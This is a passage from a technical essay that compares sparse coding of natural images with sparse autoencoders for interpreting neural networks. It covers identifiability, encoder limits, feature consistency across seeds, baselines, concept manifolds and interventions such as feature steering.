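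A dictionary that is somewhat too large can still contain most of the true elements. In the grid example, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees that a dictionary of 70 elements instead of 64 contains at least 58 of the true ones, up to an error that depends on the noise. A dictionary that is too small must leave larger errors. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur only separately, a single element halfway between them describes both with an error of 0.71, so a researcher who tolerates errors of that size may not notice that the element stands for two causes.

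Causes can also be dependent because they share a multiplier, as in the Gaussian scale mixture. Their coefficients can then have heavy tails even though all rotations fit equally well under ICA. Heavy tails are therefore enough to recover the true features only if the causes are also independent or occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

Some causes vary continuously instead of forming a list. Suppose that each image is a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle of some object and all angles are equally common. If each code uses only the nearest element, eight evenly spaced elements leave an error of at most 15 percent of the image's power. Sixteen elements reduce this to 4 percent, and more would reduce it further, so no dictionary size is correct. Rotating all the elements by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so the choice of points on the circle is also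 arbitrary.

When causes mix nonlinearly, as in occlusion, a learned dictionary can contain elements that correspond to no single cause. Suppose two bars, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), overlap, and each pixel shows the brighter of the two instead of their sum. The image is (1, 1, 1), but a linear model predicts (1, 2, 1). To describe this image exactly, a linear dictionary needs either a correction, (0, 1, 0) with a coefficient of −1, or a separate element for the combination. The separate element gives the sparser code. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) call the general problem of undoing nonlinear mixing intractable, unlike the well-studied linear problem.

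### Natural images have no answer key

Photographs probably involve all of these complications, and nobody has an independent list of the elements that produced them. It isn't clear that such a list exists. Klindt and colleagues call the assumption that a process generates data from hidden variables "somewhat controversial". They say the view that one can extract features from data is more widely accepted.

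Garfinkle and Hillar were partly motivated by the finding that different algorithms learn similar elements from natural images, which suggests that these elements may be canonical. Their theorem could explain this agreement if natural images meet its conditions. But the shapes in Olshausen and colleagues' dictionaries changed as the dictionaries grew. If there were a fixed list of true elements, we would expect a larger dictionary to keep most of them. The change fits continuous families of elements better than a fixed list, although Olshausen and colleagues varied the sparsity as well as the dictionary size.

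Without a list of true features to check against, researchers have used resemblance to V1 as a substitute test. Its advantage is that it uses evidence from outside the training images. But resemblance to V1 shows that a dictionary has found true features only if V1 cells represent such features, which is uncertain. The test also becomes circular if the same resemblance is used as evidence both that V1 uses sparse coding and that sparse coding finds the true features.

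A dictionary can also look wrong even when its codes are right. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16 × 16 image patches to half their dimensions before training. The learned elements looked like noise, but correlating the coefficients with the original patches revealed the familiar Gabor functions. Artificial networks have no V1 to compare their features with, so Klindt and colleagues propose measuring how interpretable the features are to people instead.

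## How do sparse autoencoders differ from sparse coding of images?

Researchers asked people to interpret sparse codes long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a large language model. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues computed nonnegative sparse codes for word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near each other. Volunteers saw a few words that scored high on one dimension, plus one word that didn't, and had to find the intruder. Klindt and colleagues report that precision was 46 percent for dimensions from a standard matrix factorization and 92 percent for the sparse ones. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues got a smaller gain on other word vectors, from 57 to 71 percent.

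In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT, a transformer. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, split text into short pieces called tokens and compute a vector of activations for each token at every layer. In 2023, two groups replaced sparse coding with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models and found their features easier to interpret than those from PCA or ICA. Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 features. Within a year, others had trained SAEs with millions of features on commercial models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, traces the method directly to Olshausen and Field.

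### The encoder and its sparsity rule

An SAE turns an activation vector x into coefficients a, and then into a reconstruction x̂:

a = ReLU(W(x − b₀) + b)

x̂ = Da + b₀

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary elements, which researchers usually call features, and W, b and b₀ are learned weights and offsets. Training adjusts everything together to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

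This is the 1996 objective with the absolute-value (L1) penalty and coefficients that can't be negative. The two methods differ in how they find the coefficients. Olshausen and Field searched for the best ones for each image, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass through its trained encoder, which is called amortized inference.

The penalty shrinks every active coefficient, so later variants control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest weighted sums and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE passes a weighted sum through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a sum of 0.8 gives an output of 0.8, while a ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would give 0.3. JumpReLU training also penalizes the number of active features rather than their size, much as Rehn and Sommer did for images.

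### Pixels and activations

| | Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Input | filtered pixels | activations of a trained network |
| Reason to expect sparsity | few causes per patch | superposition |
| Preprocessing | whitening and low-pass filtering | usually centering, sometimes whitening |
| Overcompleteness | about 2 to 10 times | often 7 to over 200 times |
| Inference | optimization for each patch | one pass through an encoder |
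| What an element stands for | part of an image, or a cell's receptive field | a concept that the network uses |
| Validation | recordings from neurons | explanations and interventions |

Field and Daugman measured heavy-tailed filter responses to images before anyone trained a dictionary, which gave evidence for sparsity in images. The case for sparsity in networks rests mainly on the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) define superposition as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features and y is the activity of m neurons, with m smaller than n. The features therefore have to share neurons, and their directions have to overlap.

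The overlap does little harm if few features are active at once. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04. If 20 other features are active with strength 1, their combined interference with a given feature is typically about 0.16. With 500 active, it is about 0.8, nearly as large as the feature itself. A network with many overlapping features therefore needs them to be sparse. But this argument describes what an efficient network would do, and nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check it against.

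The additive part of the hypothesis is easier to check. Klindt and colleagues added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activations for a picture of both. In ten further examples, the resemblance was well above a baseline for activations but not for pixels. Ten examples are few, but this suggests that a linear dictionary may suit activations better than photographs, where near objects hide far ones.

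Activations also differ from photographs because later layers of the network use them to predict the next token. Which directions matter to the network therefore depends on how those layers use them. The SAE objective favors accurate reconstruction of the activations, whether or not the later layers use what is reconstructed.

Squared error also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, as it did for low frequencies in unwhitened images. Whitening the activations changes which features get a dictionary element, so results from differently prepared activations aren't strictly comparable. According to earlier work cited in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the training objective, the nonlinearity and the scaling of the dictionary together determine the geometry of the learned features.

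Elements learned from image patches tend to have similar distributions of coefficients, whereas some concepts in text are thousands of times rarer than others. Rare concepts are slower to learn because an element learns only from inputs on which it is active. Under ordinary gradient descent, an element active once in 1,000 inputs learns about 100 times more slowly than one active once in 10.

### What one pass cannot compute

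The two-pixel dictionary from earlier, with the elements (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 and a penalty of 0.1, shows a limit of the SAE encoder. If an image lights only one pixel, as in (c, 0) or (0, c), the best third coefficient is 0 at any contrast c, because a single-pixel element describes the image better. If it lights both pixels equally, as in (c, c), the best third coefficient is √2c − 0.1 once c exceeds about 0.07, so it keeps growing with contrast.

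An SAE would compute this coefficient as max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). If w₁ were positive, a bright enough image (c, 0) would wrongly switch the unit on, so w₁ must be zero or negative. The same goes for w₂. Then the weighted sum for (c, c), which is (w₁ + w₂)c + b, can't increase with c, so no choice of weights and bias gives the right coefficient at every contrast.

Replacing ReLU with another function of the same weighted sum doesn't help. If w₁ + w₂ is positive, at least one weight, say w₁, must be positive, and the image ((w₁ + w₂)c/w₁, 0) gives the same sum as (c, c). The unit therefore responds identically to both images, though the correct coefficient is zero for only one of them. The same argument works if w₁ + w₂ is negative. If w₁ + w₂ is zero, the output for (c, c) doesn't change with c.

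With w₁ = w₂ = 1.314 and b = −1.314, a unit's output is correct only at contrast 1.

| Image | Best third coefficient | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.61 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 1.31 |
| (2, 2) | 2.73 | 3.94 |

How much this matters in practice therefore depends on how much the strength of a feature varies.

For an image with nonnegative pixels, the exact code with the smallest sum of coefficients has a third coefficient equal to √2 times the darker pixel. The darker pixel equals x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂), which an encoder with one hidden layer can compute. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) instead finds the code through inhibition between units. In its first step from rest, before any unit inhibits another, it subtracts the penalty from each element's match and applies a ReLU. An SAE encoder has this form, with learned weights.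 *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives the SAE in a similar way, from a network called LISTA whose layers imitate the steps of sparse inference.

TopK is a partial exception, since whether one unit is active depends on the others. With the elements themselves as encoder weights and k = 1, it picks the correct element for every image in the table. But it doesn't adjust a unit's coefficient for what the other active units already reconstruct. With k = 2, it picks the correct pair of elements for the image (2, 1), which are (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, but gives them coefficients of 2 and 2.12. Coefficients of 1 and 1.41 would reproduce the image.

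*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a sparse autoencoder's encoder can't recover the true sources exactly when N sources mix linearly into M dimensions, M is smaller than N, and two or more sources can be active at once. When source 1 is active alone, its contribution to unit 2's weighted sum can't be positive, or unit 2 would switch on by mistake. When sources 1 and 2 are active together, their contributions add, and unit 2's output must still equal source 2's strength, so source 1's contribution must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so the encoder would need N independent weighted sums, but a linear map from M dimensions can produce only M.

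The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best one. O'Neill and colleagues proved that it can't be zero for all possible codes, even when other methods can recover them perfectly. Their theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is on typical inputs, and they point out that it doesn't invalidate earlier proofs that one-layer encoders can recover randomly drawn codes, given a good starting point. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the error is largest when features are correlated or hierarchical, and concepts in text are often both.

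### Putting the competition back

O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with SAEs on artificial data with 16 sources, 8 dimensions and 3 active sources. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, the correlation between learned and true codes was over 10 percent higher for sparse coding than for an SAE. Sparse coding also did better in nearly every other setting they tried.

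The result was different on a real language model. They trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 elements for 768 dimensions, and had GPT-4o explain 500 features from each. A second instance of GPT-4o then used each explanation to predict which text would activate the feature. The table gives the median score for these predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Median score |
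|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (standard SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| LCA, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer did best by a wide margin, which counts against the worry that a more powerful encoder will produce unnatural features. Iterative inference didn't improve interpretability. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they didn't train the LCA version well, so the comparison doesn't settle whether competition helps.

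Another way to separate the encoder from the dictionary is to freeze a trained dictionary and infer the codes again with a slower method. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with orthogonal matching pursuit on two language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each reconstruction was scored by how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations, where 1 means as well as with the original activations. For the most compressed dictionaries, the slower method raised this score by 0.073 and 0.118, which closed most of the gap to much larger dictionaries. It processed 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

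*Stop Probing, Start Coding* supports the opposite conclusion. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that, in that paper's controlled experiments, iterative inference on an SAE's dictionary did not close the gap in recovering the features, so the dictionary was at fault. The two results can both be right, because better codes for a flawed dictionary can reconstruct an activation accurately without identifying what produced it.

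Vafaii and colleagues, who include Olshausen, tried to fix both parts. Their model, BeFOND, has no encoder. Each feature is on or off with some probability, and the probabilities settle over repeated steps in which overlapping features suppress one another. The learning rule compensates for how often a feature is active, so that rare features aren't learned more slowly than common ones. The team trained BeFOND on whitened activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary of 524,288 elements for 2,304 dimensions.

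| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy with one feature | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| One-pass SAEs | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka BatchTopK) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative baseline | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The accuracy is an average over 113 classification tasks in which a classifier sees a single feature. RAVEL tests whether one can change one attribute of something the network represents, such as a city's country, without disturbing the others. (BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a batch of inputs as a whole, and its Matryoshka version nests small dictionaries inside larger ones.)

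BeFOND's advantage is large on RAVEL and small on classification, and it shrinks further with five features. The iterative baseline did worse than the one-pass SAEs, so iteration alone isn't enough to beat them. The comparison with Gemma Scope, which used 160 times as much text, is harder to interpret than it seems because those SAEs kept their own preprocessing.

### Do the same features come back?

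If SAEs found a network's true features, training one twice should give the same dictionary. In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights, and paired features by the similarity of their weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of features had a counterpart in the other run. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

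Sparse coding of images reliably produces Gabor functions, but this was judged by a looser standard than the one applied to sparse autoencoders. Ringach and others compared the distribution of shapes, ignoring each element's position and orientation in the image patch. Two runs that covered the same positions and orientations slightly differently would pass that comparison. Paulo and Belrose required individual features to match, because people want to use them individually. For example, a researcher who reports that a network has a feature for deception would want to find it again after retraining the autoencoder.

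Defenders have two replies. Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued later in 2025 that consistency depends on the training recipe, and reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful decomposition instead of a list of what the network really uses. The second reply gives up the claim that the dictionary is such a list, though it can't be the only reading that fits the evidence.

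Dictionary size causes a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller SAE had missed, while others could only replace features it already had. They then trained a second SAE on the dictionary elements of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, so the Einstein feature wasn't a basic unit.

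The dictionaries of Olshausen and colleagues also changed as they grew. We would expect a sparsity penalty to produce a feature for Einstein, because it favors a single merged element for causes that often occur together. The merged element isn't necessarily a mistake, since a network may well represent Einstein separately from German scientists in general, but we can't determine from sparsity whether it does.

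### Random networks and simple baselines

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, asked whether good explanations depend on what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. Automated explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

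Text is already sparse, with one token at each position out of tens of thousands, and a random network still maps different tokens to different directions. A dictionary can recover those directions, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to explain. When Bricken and colleagues ran a random-network control on their one-layer model in 2023, they found many single-token features and others that they couldn't make sense of. A defender of SAEs can therefore argue that the effects of training appear in the more abstract features, which an average score hides. That criticism of the score seems right to me, but it also means the score can't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

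The study of V1 had the same trouble with Gabor-like filters, which rival theories predict too and which Linsker obtained even from random noise.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help classifiers detect concepts in a language model's activations. They used 113 datasets and concentrated on hard conditions where interpretable features ought to have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Classifiers trained on SAE features did better on some datasets. But adding them to a toolkit of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent improvement when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset without looking at the test data.

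The closest counterpart in vision is Eichhorn and colleagues' finding that oriented filters reduced redundancy by only about 3 percent more than plain whitening. In both cases the learned features look far better than the simple baseline but perform about the same. The parallel is imperfect, because an ordinary classifier needs labels for a concept that someone has already thought of. The main reason for training SAEs was to find concepts nobody has thought of, and Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments don't test that. BeFOND's better scores don't rebut Kantamneni and colleagues' results, because those scores compare dictionaries with one another.

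Measures of interpretability may not agree with one another. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained SAEs on three vision networks. They gave a language model captions of image patches along with a feature's activations. The model proposed a concept for the feature, then predicted its activations on other images. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and a user study supported the procedure. The standard measures, including reconstruction, sparsity and overlap between elements, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Physiologists had a similar problem with sparseness, since the same cell can count as distributed or very sparse depending on the measure.

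### Curved concepts and neighboring patches

Some of these failures may occur because sparse autoencoders learn separate directions for concepts that the network represents as continuous families. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B for days, ages, temperatures and colors lie along smooth curves and surfaces. Moving the activations gradually from the center of those for "Wednesday" to the center of those for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions just as gradually, so the shape affects the network's output.

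An SAE can represent such a family in more than one way. For a circle, the elements (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) reproduce every point exactly with at most two active. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because one small group of elements spans the whole shape. Their guarantee of capture requires the elements to overlap little, which is the coherence limit from the theory of sparse codes. The alternative, which they call tiling, is for many elements to each cover a short stretch of the shape. The L1 penalty encourages tiling if there are spare elements. The point on the circle halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an L1 penalty of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with the four elements, but only 1 with an element of its own.

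In practice they found a mixture, which they call dilution, in which many redundant elements are active at once without clearly separate roles. In artificial data, capture worked best when about four elements were active per input and got worse with fewer or more. They could still recover the families afterwards by looking for groups of features that tend to occur together or exclude each other.

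This gives the defenders a better explanation of why different seeds produce different features. Rotating all the elements around a circle gives an equally good tiling, so two runs can learn entirely different features that cover the same circle. This would also explain why steering with a single feature often has erratic effects, since moving the activations in a straight line takes them off the curve. But it explains the 30 percent figure only if most of the unmatched features belong to such families, which hasn't been shown for language models in general. In vision, independent subspace analysis and the sparse manifold transform were attempts to recover such families from their individual elements.

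SAEs also make an assumption of independence. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that an SAE for a vision network treats every patch of an image separately, so shuffling the patches doesn't change its objective. Yet in the vision network DINOv2, a patch's true neighbors predict its activations better than random patches from the same image do. The SAE's objective doesn't reward using one feature for a whole lawn, and the SAE often leaves holes or switches features partway across.

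Their alternative splits each code into a part that neighboring patches share and a part for local detail. It recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings and gave more interpretable features on DINOv2, but lost some fine detail in the reconstruction. The artificial data followed the model's assumptions, so the DINOv2 result is stronger evidence. Schwartz and Simoncelli's bow tie had shown the same weakness in codes for images, although the neighbors in that case shared a contrast rather than a concept.

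### Where the parallel breaks

Chettih and Harvey could make one V1 neuron fire and watch its neighbors. In an artificial network, researchers can add any feature to any activation, by any amount, and run the same input again with nothing else changed. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues took a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and fixed it at ten times its usual maximum. The model then described itself as the bridge. No comparable experiment exists for a model of V1, and even a perfect match between the model's receptive fields and those of real neurons would only be a correlation.

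In the same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues used interventions for a more practical purpose, to correct a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions but had learned to rely on gender. After people inspected the features it used and removed those that seemed irrelevant, the classifier relied on gender much less. Bhalla and colleagues cite other uses, such as debugging deployed models and finding candidate biomarkers in a network trained on epigenetic data.

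An intervention shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the direction is one of the network's own units. If two features each change the output, their sum does too. RAVEL is stricter because it also penalizes side effects, but a merged feature could still pass if the test never varies its parts separately.

Complete access to the network also makes it easier to run controls and comparisons. Nobody can rerun a cat's development from a different starting point, or record from every neuron in its V1 and every connection between them. With artificial networks, Heap and colleagues randomized the weights as a control, and anyone can train two networks on the same text and compare them. Liu and colleagues show why such comparisons should use features. If two networks mix the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons each, in unrelated ways, a standard similarity score for their raw activity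 is only about 0.1, even though the features are identical. In pretrained vision and language models, they found that SAE features were more alike across models than raw activations were. This is some of the better evidence that SAEs recover something real, but Heap and colleagues' control suggests that part of what two models share may come from the data rather than from what the models learned.
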